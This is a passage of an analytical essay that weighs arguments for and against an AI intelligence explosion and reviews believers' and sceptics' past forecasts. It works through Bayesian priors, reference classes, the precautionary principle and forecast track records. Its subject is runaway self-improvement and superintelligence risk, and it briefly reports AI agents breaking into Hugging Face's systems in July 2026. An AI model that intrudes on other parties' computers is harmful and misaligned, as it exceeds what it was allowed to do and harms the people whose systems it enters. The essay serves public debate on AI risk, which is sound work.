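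Hutter also asked whether intelligence has a ceiling. It does in noughts and crosses, because anyone can learn to play perfectly and no greater mind could do better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but nobody has enough computing power to find it. Suppose that perfect chess scores 1 and a program's score, I, climbs from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. On this scale the gains shrink. If we measure the same program by 1/(1 − I) instead, its score climbs from 10 to 100 to 1,000 and can grow without limit. Hutter thought the first scale more natural for chess, but he pointed out that a tiny advantage can sometimes decide the outcome, as a split second does in a race.

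On the measure that Hutter developed with Legg, intelligence in general has a maximum, though no real machine can reach it. Hutter doubted that people are near this maximum but could not rule it out. Walsh saw no reason to think that the limits on intelligence are either close to our level or far beyond it. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues judged it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. Engineers can copy a machine exactly, including its memories, and can improve its hardware to give it more working memory and speed, none of which they can do with a person. This is a good reason to expect machines to exceed individual people, but it does not show how quickly they would do so.

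Walsh also objected to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin showed that we are less special than we thought, and it isn't clear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. Believers reply that we are the only creatures able to design new intelligence. Walsh answered that this assumes what they need to prove, since we may not be clever enough to build a machine that could start a runaway.

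However, the human level matters in practice because people currently do AI research, so a machine that can do their jobs adds to the workforce. The level that matters is therefore an AI researcher's skill at each part of the job, which machines can pass one part at a time. This supports Walsh against anyone who expects a sudden change on the day a machine equals a person, but it doesn't rule out a feedback loop that speeds up gradually.

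Walsh thought one of the strongest arguments against a singularity was that doing a task well differs from being able to improve at it. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition by 2016, but the systems that recognised speech did nothing to improve deep learning. People had to do that through hard work. Humans also find it easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning, and average IQ, before test-makers adjust the scores, has risen only slowly over a century.

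The distinction is sound, but AI research is a task that a system can learn to do. The faster methods of multiplying matrices are a small example, since matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's computation. Human or artificial engineers can also edit a program directly, whereas nobody can rewrite their own brain. Walsh's other main doubt, that returns would diminish, now matters more, because it applies even to a machine that is excellent at AI research.

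### Brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that ability depends on environment and culture as well as the brain. According to Summify's summary, *François Chollet*, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that intelligence emerges from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment, and that the story of an explosion leaves out the bottlenecks that would appear. Isaac Newton, born 20,000 years earlier with the same brain but no algebra, books or telescopes, would not have discovered the law of gravity. If Chollet is right, a machine's surroundings would soon hold it back if it improved only itself.

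Chollet wrote that believers in an intelligence explosion regard intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their environment. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky called this a good description of a human as seen by a chimpanzee, and added that the civilisation of 2017 would in some sense have looked like magic to people in 1517.

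His two examples support opposite sides. Chimpanzees and people have different brains, and no upbringing will turn a chimpanzee into an engineer. But people in 1517 had much the same brains as ours, so the advances of the past five centuries came from accumulated knowledge and tools, as Chollet would expect.

Today's AI systems begin with much of that accumulated knowledge, because their developers train them on what people have written. Genewein and colleagues also think it plausible that highly advanced AI systems would eventually develop their own culture much faster than people do, since they could share what they learn directly. They compare superintelligence with institutions rather than individuals. Their informal standard is a system that could reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and could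 do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. If a machine met this standard, much of Chollet's objection would no longer hold, though the machine would still depend on chip factories and laboratories, which cannot be copied like software.

Yudkowsky also noted that computers had recently become much better at the board game Go in a short time without any self-improving AI. But Go is a favourable case because its whole environment can be simulated on a computer, so a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything to happen in the world.

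Chollet wrote his essay before today's large language models existed, and he is now trying to build human-level AI himself. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he believes that making models larger has run its course as a route to intelligence. He thinks the emphasis on size led people to confuse memorised skills with general intelligence, and that the field is moving towards systems that can work out solutions to new problems, as a programmer does.

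Chollet has also designed tests of that ability. In a comment quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison, he described the first, ARC-AGI-1, as the simplest possible test of how well a system handles the unfamiliar. He said that passing it showed only that a system had some ability to adapt, while failing it showed almost none. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent on the test, and its o3 model scored 75.7 per cent in December 2024. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), a podcast episode from March, introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a system learns in entirely new environments.

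The rise in scores on the first test shows that machines can improve quickly at something Chollet considers central to intelligence. That weakens any suggestion that they can only repeat what they have memorised. It does not refute his 2017 essay, because machines could become as adaptable as people and still depend on their surroundings for further progress. His work on human-level AI is also consistent with the essay, just as Walsh was consistent in expecting superhuman AI without an intelligence explosion.

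### AI as a normal technology

While Chollet argued about what limits a machine's ability, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more concerned with what limits its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

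They divide the path from invention to effect into stages. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives software as an example. Researchers first develop a method, here the large language model. Companies then build it into products, such as code editors. Early adopters use these products, for instance to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people adapt what they do to the technology, which in this case might lead to software tailored to each user. Rapid progress at the first stage need not produce equally rapid progress at the last, and a model's test score does not show whether anyone will find a product based on it useful.

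An article by the technology publisher O'Reilly repeats Sam Altman's admission that fewer than 1 per cent of free ChatGPT users, and fewer than 7 per cent of paying ones, had been using the more capable "reasoning" models on a given day. People evidently don't change their habits just because something better is available. But this delay in adoption can be short, because a company can make the better model the default.

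Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended the argument. According to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, their May 2025 post *AGI Is Not a Milestone* called it "seductive but misguided" to treat human-level AI as a milestone on the way to transformative AI. They argued that there is no threshold of ability at which sudden effects would follow. In July, they asked whether AI could slow science down, and discussed the "production-progress paradox". If producing more research does not guarantee more progress, the 20 million artificial researchers in the argument by Chan and colleagues would not guarantee it either.

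They published a guide to their position in September 2025. According to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they find little middle ground with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, because the two sides make different assumptions about how technology changes society. O'Reilly also quotes Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would follow the usual slow pattern.

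He may well be right about the effects on society. Hospitals, schools and courts would probably take years to decide what to do with a superintelligent system. But a runaway could happen before they had decided anything, because the research that drives it happens inside the companies that build the models. Those companies can use a new model themselves without persuading a customer, retraining another firm's staff or waiting for a regulator to approve a product.

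*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own work, describes how quickly this kind of adoption can happen. Until 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote code much as people did at other technology companies. Over the next two years, they used chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into their files by hand. From 2025, they had agents that could write and edit whole files. The methods, products and users were all in one organisation, and the move from the first stage to the third took only a few years.

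Even so, a laboratory's researchers must also adapt by learning which results they can trust and reorganising their work around the new tools, and the people who check results may become the slowest part of the process. The laboratory also depends on the outside world for chips, electricity and money. If customers adopt AI slowly, revenue grows slowly, and unless investors make up the difference, the laboratory can buy less computing power for research. Slow adoption could then hold back a runaway indirectly, but only if the research needs a growing supply of computers, which the software argument assumes it doesn't.

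In their stages, Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that AI affects the world through people who choose to use it, which is how electricity and the internet spread. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 affected another company's computers even though no one there had chosen to use them.

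## How much evidence the forecast needs

Two people can agree about everything AI has done so far and still disagree about how likely a runaway is, because one of them thought it far less likely to begin with. Sceptics usually make this point with the Sagan standard, the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Sagan made the sentence famous in 1980 in his television series *Cosmos*, while discussing visits by aliens. Truzzi had published a very similar one a few years earlier.

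The idea goes back to Hume's essay on miracles, published in 1748. If a witness reports that a dead man came back to life, Hume advises asking whether it would be a greater miracle for the report to be true or for the witness to be lying or mistaken, and rejecting the greater miracle. Hume also discussed a case much closer to the singularity. An Indian prince who had always lived in a hot country refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly in wanting very strong testimony, although the reports were true. Nothing in the prince's experience contradicted ice, but he had never been anywhere cold enough to see it. A runaway is similar, because no known law of nature forbids it but nobody has seen one.

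### The standard in use

In early 2026, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, applied the rule to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a review for Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. He understood them to claim that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence, which will inevitably kill everyone. He called this claim extraordinary and complained that they supported it with "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Barnett and colleagues had made a similar complaint in November 2025.

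Chilson's main example is the book's definition of intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. Google Maps predicts how long a journey will take but cannot clear the traffic, so prediction and steering are different abilities. If the definition includes both, any sufficiently intelligent machine will shape the world by definition, and nobody has to produce evidence that it would. This criticism is fair, but Chilson also asserted that language models cannot act in the world, and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans are conventional software that people can read. That position is hard to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face a few months later.

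The word "inevitably" makes the claim much more extraordinary. Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion possible but far from certain, which takes much less evidence to support.

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer applied the standard to anyone who expects civilisation to change beyond recognition in their own lifetime. He accepted that we could be living in a special time, but wrote that this "would be an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence". He named Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Altman and Scott Alexander among those who ignore the point. In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, he wrote that the scientific evidence for a runaway is nowhere near adequate, and that no computer scientist has equations proving it must happen.

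A forecast doesn't need proof that something must happen. Weather forecasters, for example, have excellent equations but may still give only a 70 per cent chance of rain. Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "evidence". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *beware of non evidence based argumentation*, complained that recent forecasts of early human-level AI had no evidence. In January 2026 its author added a note explaining that the post used the word as people do in evidence-based policy, where officials usually want trials or measured results. Nobody can run a trial of an event that has never occurred. In a wider sense, a fact is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false.

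### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns this wider sense into arithmetic:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone gives the runaway a 1 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 99. They then learn something that is three times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. Their odds rise to 3 to 99, or about 3 per cent. To get from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, they would need evidence 99 times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false.

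Counting cases gives the same result. If 100 of 10,000 forecasts are true, and a kind of evidence turns up for 60 per cent of true forecasts and 20 per cent of false ones, then it turns up for 60 true forecasts and 1,980 false ones. About 97 per cent of the forecasts with this evidence are still false.

| Starting belief | After evidence three times likelier if true | Strength of evidence needed to reach 50% |
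|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 999 times likelier |
| 1% | 3% | 99 times |
| 5% | 14% | 19 times |
| 10% | 25% | 9 times |
| 20% | 43% | 4 times |

Evidence is "extraordinary" if it would be much harder to explain were the claim false than were it true, whether or not it is spectacular. A company head's announcement that the singularity has begun provides very little evidence, since company heads have reasons to say so either way. A machine's proof of a new theorem is good evidence that machines can do mathematics, but much weaker evidence of a runaway, because we would expect such proofs from steady progress too.

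Surveys of experts can have the same weakness. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini examined the surveys that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. Only 31 per cent of the people approached had replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. People who go to a conference about human-level AI probably expect it whether or not it is coming.

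Weak pieces of evidence can add up. Someone who gives the forecast a 1 per cent chance, then finds five independent facts that are each three times more likely if the forecast is true, should raise that chance to about 71 per cent (3⁵ is 243, so odds of 1 to 99 become 243 to 99). The calculation works only if the facts are independent. Predictions from five executives who read the same essays and compete for the same investors are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

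A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if the claim implies that there should be some. In early 2026, DeBoer used this reasoning in *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?* after a website where AI agents talked to one another had persuaded some people that something momentous was under way. If a superintelligence were already at work, life would hardly be going on as normal, so the fact that it is going on as normal is strong evidence that there isn't one. It is much weaker evidence against there being one in 2035, because a forecast for 2035 allows for a normal 2026.

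### Where the starting figure comes from

The dispute is about the starting probability, which statisticians call the prior, rather than the arithmetic. Forecasters usually base the prior on a reference class, the set of past cases they compare with the new one.

DeBoer's reference class is the whole of human history. He assumes it has lasted 250,000 years and will, conservatively, last another 50,000, so a 100-year life covers one part in 3,000. Alexander disputed this in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. As with Shermer's version of the argument, the figure would be much higher if deBoer counted people instead of years. But most of the serious disagreement is over three other reference classes.

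One possible reference class is failed doomsday prophecies. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions Malthus's prediction of a population catastrophe, the Y2K bug, and Yudkowsky's own earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The best defence of using this class is that it measures how reliable a certain kind of argument is. Each prophet had a plausible mechanism and a persuasive style, but could not show that the method had worked before. If the new forecast has the same features, the old failures are relevant even though their subjects were different.

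A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next prophecy will come true. If something has happened s times in n trials, and we know nothing else, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 200 failed prophecies and no successes, that is about 0.5 per cent.

Nobody would survive to record a correct prophecy of extinction, so the record can contain only failed ones. Some of these cases are also poor examples of failure. Y2K caused little damage partly because programmers spent years repairing the software. Shariatmadari himself adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right, and that we have every incentive to disbelieve this warning.

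Another candidate is the class of general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which spread through the whole economy. According to Fisher and Severini, economists often put AI in this class, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Its strength is that it compares AI with other technologies, whereas the class of prophecies compares it with things people have said. Economists also have good records of how several of these technologies spread, which usually took decades.

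But lists of such technologies have only about two dozen entries. With no runaways in 24 cases, Laplace's rule gives about 4 per cent, eight times the figure from the prophecies. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far less knowable than electricity or the internet. If so, the class is weaker evidence about AI, and a forecaster should be more open to probabilities both above and below 4 per cent.

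Believers prefer to use past jumps in the rate of economic growth as the reference class. By the economist Robin Hanson's very rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years once they farmed. Since the Industrial Revolution, it has doubled about every 20 years. Another jump as large as the last would cut the doubling time to about five months. The argument for this class is that it contains the only events in our history that resemble what believers predict. Someone who looks only at inventions or prophecies leaves those events out, and so will find no precedent.

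There have been only two jumps, though, and the figures for prehistory are guesses. How likely a third one seems also depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of the economy. Two jumps in 300,000 years make another one this century seem very unlikely. But the economy doubled about eleven times under farming before industry replaced it, and it has already doubled roughly ten times under industry, so another jump might be about due. Both earlier changes took generations to spread, so they are precedents for a much faster economy, but not for a change that happens within a few years.

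Malthus's failure supports two of these classes, the prophecies and the growth jumps. In 1798 he wrote that population would always press against the food supply, which describes most earlier centuries quite well, but industry was about to raise the growth rate permanently. He belongs with the failed prophets, but his prophecy failed because he expected growth to continue at its past rate.

Nobody has a neutral method for choosing between the classes, but someone unsure which is right could take a weighted average of their figures. If they gave half the weight to the prophecies at 0.5 per cent, three-tenths to the technologies at 4 per cent and a fifth to the growth jumps at, say, 20 per cent, the average would be about 5 per cent, most of it from the growth jumps. A sceptic whose prior is far below 1 per cent therefore needs to be very sure that those jumps are irrelevant. However, anyone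 can raise the average by adding a fanciful class with a high figure, and people have to argue for the weights they choose.

### Who has to prove what

Sceptics place the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim. Believers in a runaway make one, but so does anyone who forecasts that nothing unusual will happen. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer wrote that expecting tomorrow to be more or less like today is "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make". That is true of tomorrow, but the expectation is less safe over decades. If each year brings a 1 per cent chance of a drastic break with the past, the chance of at least one such break in 50 years is 39 per cent.

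To his credit, deBoer turned his expectation into something people can check. In February 2026 he offered Alexander a bet that the US economy would stay basically "normal" for three years. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes his reason for choosing the economy, which is that economic terms are more or less objective while "AGI" and "the Singularity" let people move the goalposts. A post by a LessWrong user, zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, lists several of the conditions. For deBoer to win, all of them must hold on 14 February 2029:

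- Unemployment is no higher than 18 per cent.
- At least 68 per cent of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force.
- No occupational category in the official statistics has lost half its jobs.
- After inflation, GDP is between 30 per cent below and 35 per cent above its level of February 2026.
- Labour productivity has not grown by more than 8 per cent in any one year, or by more than 20 per cent over the three years.

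These limits favour deBoer. Unemployment was just under 15 per cent in the worst month of the pandemic, and labour productivity could grow by 6 per cent a year, roughly three times its usual rate, without exceeding either productivity limit. Zeshen would side with him on everything except the occupations, because some categories are so small that one of them could easily lose half its jobs. A win for deBoer would refute people who expected an economic upheaval by 2029, but it wouldn't show that no runaway is coming or has already started, since AI research could speed up inside a few companies well before it changed the national accounts. He could also lose because of a war or another pandemic.

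The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, argued in 2011 that very confident denial needs as much support as very confident belief. He split the forecast into three steps: human-level AI within a hundred years, rapid and repeated self-improvement if that happens, and a transformed world if that happens too. He thought that justifying a probability of 1 per cent for human-level AI would take a deep insight into how human thought differs from computing, and that nobody had one. He judged that a reasonable person could give each of the first two steps a probability of 10 to 90 per cent, and the last 20 to 90 per cent. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole forecast of between 0.2 per cent and just over 70 per cent.

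A reader objected that this method would give respectable odds to any teacup in the sky, merely because we lack information about it. Nielsen answered with Bertrand Russell's teapot, which he placed in orbit around Saturn. We know that very few spacecraft have gone to Saturn and that engineers would have noticed the extra weight, so we can be nearly certain the teapot isn't there. His answer works for the teapot, but it doesn't show that 10 per cent is the right floor when we know little. Even then, we know that most detailed stories about the future turn out to be false. Nielsen and his reader start from different priors, his near the middle and the reader's near zero, and each asks what would justify moving away from it.

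Believers sometimes argue that nobody has produced a good reason why a runaway couldn't happen. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that this "argument from absence of counterarguments" gets weaker the further ahead one looks. He asked whether anyone before 1950 had written a forecast of the 21st century that doesn't now seem mostly quaint. His point applies to any forecast of the distant future, so it also weakens sceptics' confident claims about what won't happen by 2100.

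Fisher and Severini give the fullest account of how the burden of proof is divided. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and they divide each group into cautious and bold. Cautious transformationalists such as Bostrom think the change is likely, while bold ones such as Kurzweil think it is inevitable. Cautious skeptics accept long-range forecasting but expect progress to follow a different curve, while bold ones doubt that anyone can forecast technology so far ahead.

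Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have more to prove. To justify believing that human-level AI is on the horizon, transformationalists must argue that intelligence without biology is possible and that we could recognise it, that history works in much the same way over very long periods, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. The boldest must also be certain of all this, which Fisher and Severini think is closer to faith than to science. They consider the cautious version difficult but not impossible to defend.

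This describes well what Kurzweil has to prove, but it fits the software argument badly. Chan and colleagues need AI to take over nearly all of AI research, and the returns to that research to stay above a certain level. They don't need technology as a whole to grow exponentially or history to follow a constant law. Fisher and Severini say that the questions dividing the two camps cannot be answered with scientific proof. That may be true of the overall course of history, but researchers can at least try to measure the returns to AI research.

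Skeptics also take on a burden of proof when they make their own forecasts. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, believes that growth under competition follows an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had warned that his forecast was only notional, but his error shows that a prediction that growth will level off is incomplete without an estimate of where.

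Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of MIRI, wrote a guide for sceptics called *What Should Skeptics Believe about the Singularity?* Chris Hallquist published it as a guest post on his blog and explained that Muehlhauser wanted to set out the issues so that sceptics could test "a variety of claims" and reach their own conclusions, not to convert them to his views. The historian and atheist writer Richard Carrier recommended it as a model of how to approach speculative claims. Some of Carrier's readers were unconvinced. One, who had worked in AI for about 15 years, said flying cars should be far easier and asked what had happened to them.

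Muehlhauser was not neutral, since he ran an organisation that depended on people taking the subject seriously. But it is right to test the claims separately, because they aren't equally plausible to begin with. The claim that a machine could match a human brain is modest for anyone who thinks the brain is a physical object. The claim that machines will do so by 2029 is bolder, and the claim that they will then improve at an ever faster rate needs its own evidence. The philosopher David Thorstad has applied the Sagan standard to that last claim alone.

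### Belief and preparation

How much evidence people need before they act depends on the drawbacks of acting and the harm a mistake would do. A juror who thinks a defendant is probably guilty should still acquit if there is reasonable doubt, and a householder who is almost sure there will be no fire still buys insurance. Someone can therefore want to prepare for a runaway without believing that one will happen.

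Some people go further and appeal to the precautionary principle. As Shermer describes it in his 2024 article for Skeptic, the principle holds that if something could do great harm to many people, sceptics must show that it is harmless, even if there is no evidence that it is harmful. He objects that it is difficult to prove a negative such as the absence of future harm, and that the principle causes unnecessary public alarm and private anxiety. He adds that a pause in AI research would itself do harm by delaying medicines and other benefits.

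The first objection defeats the principle as Shermer states it, because nobody could prove any powerful technology harmless in advance, so the rule would forbid them all. But governments adopted a weaker version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under that version, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, and nobody has to prove a negative. Shermer's other two objections remain as drawbacks to weigh against the benefits, though the alarm a warning causes has no bearing on whether it is true.

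Even a low probability of a runaway can justify preparing for one. Suppose a runaway would do a trillion dollars' worth of damage, and a monitoring scheme that costs a billion would prevent a tenth of it. The scheme is worth its price if the chance of a runaway is above 1 per cent. A sceptic who puts the chance at 5 per cent should support the scheme, despite being 95 per cent confident that it will prove unnecessary. One who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent should oppose it. The dispute about the prior therefore still matters, but at much lower probabilities than those that would justify believing a runaway will happen.

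More drastic measures need a higher probability of a runaway to justify them. According to Chilson, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to criminalise AI research and forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced chips without oversight. They also want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centres, by air strikes if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war. Such a programme would do enormous harm, most of it certain, and it risks a catastrophe of the kind it is meant to prevent. A 5 per cent chance of a runaway could not justify it without much more evidence about what the runaway would do.

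*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) takes a position between Chilson's and theirs. Kraus thinks nobody yet knows how hard it is to give a superintelligence acceptable goals, whether one with bad goals could defeat humanity, or what will happen before one exists. He considers Yudkowsky's near-certainty premature. But he warns sceptics that uncertainty counts against their position too, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

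This reasoning also needs a limit. If the possible loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it seems to justify almost any sacrifice, and anybody can invent a story with a large enough loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an unarmed thief who promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. The argument for guarding against a runaway is stronger than the mugger's if the probability of a runaway really is a few per cent, but someone has to defend that figure with evidence other than the size of the disaster.

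Preparation can also change the odds. Vinge expected people to stop at nothing to build superhuman machines first, because the advantage would be so great. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. If a government responds to a 5 per cent chance by racing to build the machine before its rivals, it makes the event more likely, whereas paying for monitoring does not.

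## How past forecasts by believers and sceptics turned out

People were predicting dates for a runaway in technology before electronic computers existed, and sceptics have been saying what machines will not do for almost as long as there have been machines. The same rule can be used to judge both kinds of forecast. A forecast is refuted if its date passes without the predicted event, or if something it ruled out happens. It is weakened if it is still open but later evidence has counted against it. Some forecasts are too vague to judge, and some aren't due yet.

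### Believers' dates

The American historian Henry Adams may have made the first failed forecast of a singularity. In 1904, according to Fisher and Severini, he based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling of coal output, and he later applied it to human thought. By 1909 he expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" in or before 2025. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong. Coal output had doubled about every ten years in the later 19th century. At that rate, the world would have mined nearly 6,000 times as much coal in 2025 as in 1900, but it mined roughly ten times as much. If "infinity" only meant bewildering change, the forecast can't be tested, though an admirer could point out that Altman announced the singularity just one year after Adams's deadline.

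*Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter about Kurzweil and his forerunners, quotes I. J. Good's view in 1962 that a computer able to design a better computer was likely by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. A few years later he allowed until 2000. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* recalls that Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate, said in 1957 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected human-level AI in three to eight years. None of these predictions came true by the date given.

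Vinge's thirty-year forecast period for a superhuman mind ended in 2023 with no sign of one, but the latest date in his range, 2030, has not yet passed.

Kurzweil's record is harder to assess because he has made so many predictions. He correctly predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000, and in 1999 that drones would be common in war by 2009. But in 2009 he said that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, and it could not.

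In 2010 Ray Kurzweil marked 147 of his own predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, which gave him an accuracy of 86 per cent. Counting only the entirely correct predictions would have given 78 per cent, and including the partly correct ones would have given 98 per cent. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates have been much lower. That is plausible, because when a prediction says that something will be "common", the marker has to decide how widespread it must be to count.

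Even an agreed score for Kurzweil's forecasts would need to be compared with a baseline, because someone who predicted only that computers would get smaller, cheaper and more widespread would also have done well over those years. A good record on chess and drones is also weak evidence about whether machines that design machines will lead to a runaway in intelligence. Kurzweil's main forecast, human-level AI by 2029, isn't due yet.

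### *AI 2027*, marked by its authors

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. His co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose to write a detailed story because detail makes it easier to examine, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true.

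Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantitative prediction a pace, where 100 per cent means that progress was on schedule and 50 per cent means that it was half as fast. The average across categories was about 65 per cent. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions was 75 per cent, but seven of them were about computing power, and the group did not want that subject to dominate the result. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

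Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the group had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5. AI tools also sped up research less than the group had expected.

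The group published a graph predicting how quickly the length of coding tasks that AI can complete would grow, but the graph contained an error that affects one of the marks. Progress ran at 66 per cent of the pace predicted by the published curve, or 104 per cent of the pace on the curve that the group says its model should have produced. A strict marker would use the published curve, because that was the forecast people read.

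At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of through 2027. When the group allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, it estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. Adjusting the dates this way is fair, but it assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order. The scenario puts the runaway in 2027, so the events of 2025 could not test it. A forecaster who expected AI to keep improving steadily would have got many of the same things right.

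*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted human-level AI by 2027. A scorecard posted on the Effective Altruism Forum (*Situational Awareness*, 2026) rated three of the essay's main predictions as on track in mid-2026, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

### Sceptics' claims

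Sceptics give fewer dates, so fewer of their claims can fail. In a talk on AI forecasting, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared two early forecasts, one from each side, that proved equally wrong. The scientists at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, hoped to get close to human-level AI with a few months' work. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential.

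The writer and technologist Ramez Naam made a more careful claim in the *Popular Science* article, from about 2014. He noted that IBM's Watson could win a quiz but couldn't play chess or drive a car, and concluded that AI was not trending towards generality at all: "We're just building better and better specialized systems." This described the systems of the time well but has proved wrong about the trend, because a single language model now holds conversations, writes programs and attempts mathematical proofs. Naam's other point, that a program doesn't improve itself to godlike intelligence as soon as someone runs it, still stands.

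Shermer wrote in a 2012 Scientific American column that human-level AI was "centuries away". If that means at least two centuries, only the arrival of such AI before about 2212 could refute him. The evidence since has weakened his view a great deal. In 2026 machines write most of the code at the companies that build them, which would be surprising if human-level AI were centuries away, and much less surprising if it were decades away or nearer. But those machines still fail at things that skilled people can do, so they don't refute him.

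Shermer's joke that the singularity will always be ten years away does not fit Kurzweil's forecast. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 17 years away when Shermer wrote and is now three years away.

Short-range forecasts are easier to check. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor assesses 12 predictions made between 2023 and 2025 about what would happen by the end of 2025. She judged ten false or mostly false, one partly correct and one correct. Nine of those ten overestimated AI progress, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human and Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90 per cent of code within six months. The tenth was Taylor's own prediction that language models would keep failing at simple word puzzles. The correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, who said that no system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks on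 which he had a bet.

She warns that this was a convenience sample, and that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect striking progress. Her list also includes sceptical forecasts whose deadlines have not yet passed, such as Taylor G. Lunt's prediction that AI will not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027.

### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known systematic check of past forecasts came from researchers who took the singularity seriously. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used 257 statements about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected. Of these, 95 could be treated as predicting a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, the midpoint of a range, or the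 median expert's answer in a survey. The sample is small compared with the estimate, cited in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

Forecasts were often fifty years apart. Of the 95 predictions, 34 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, the most common range. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and their time horizons were distributed in much the same way. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* cites Bostrom's view that twenty years is the "sweet spot" for prophets of radical change, because it is near enough to matter but far enough off that the prophet may have retired before anyone can check.

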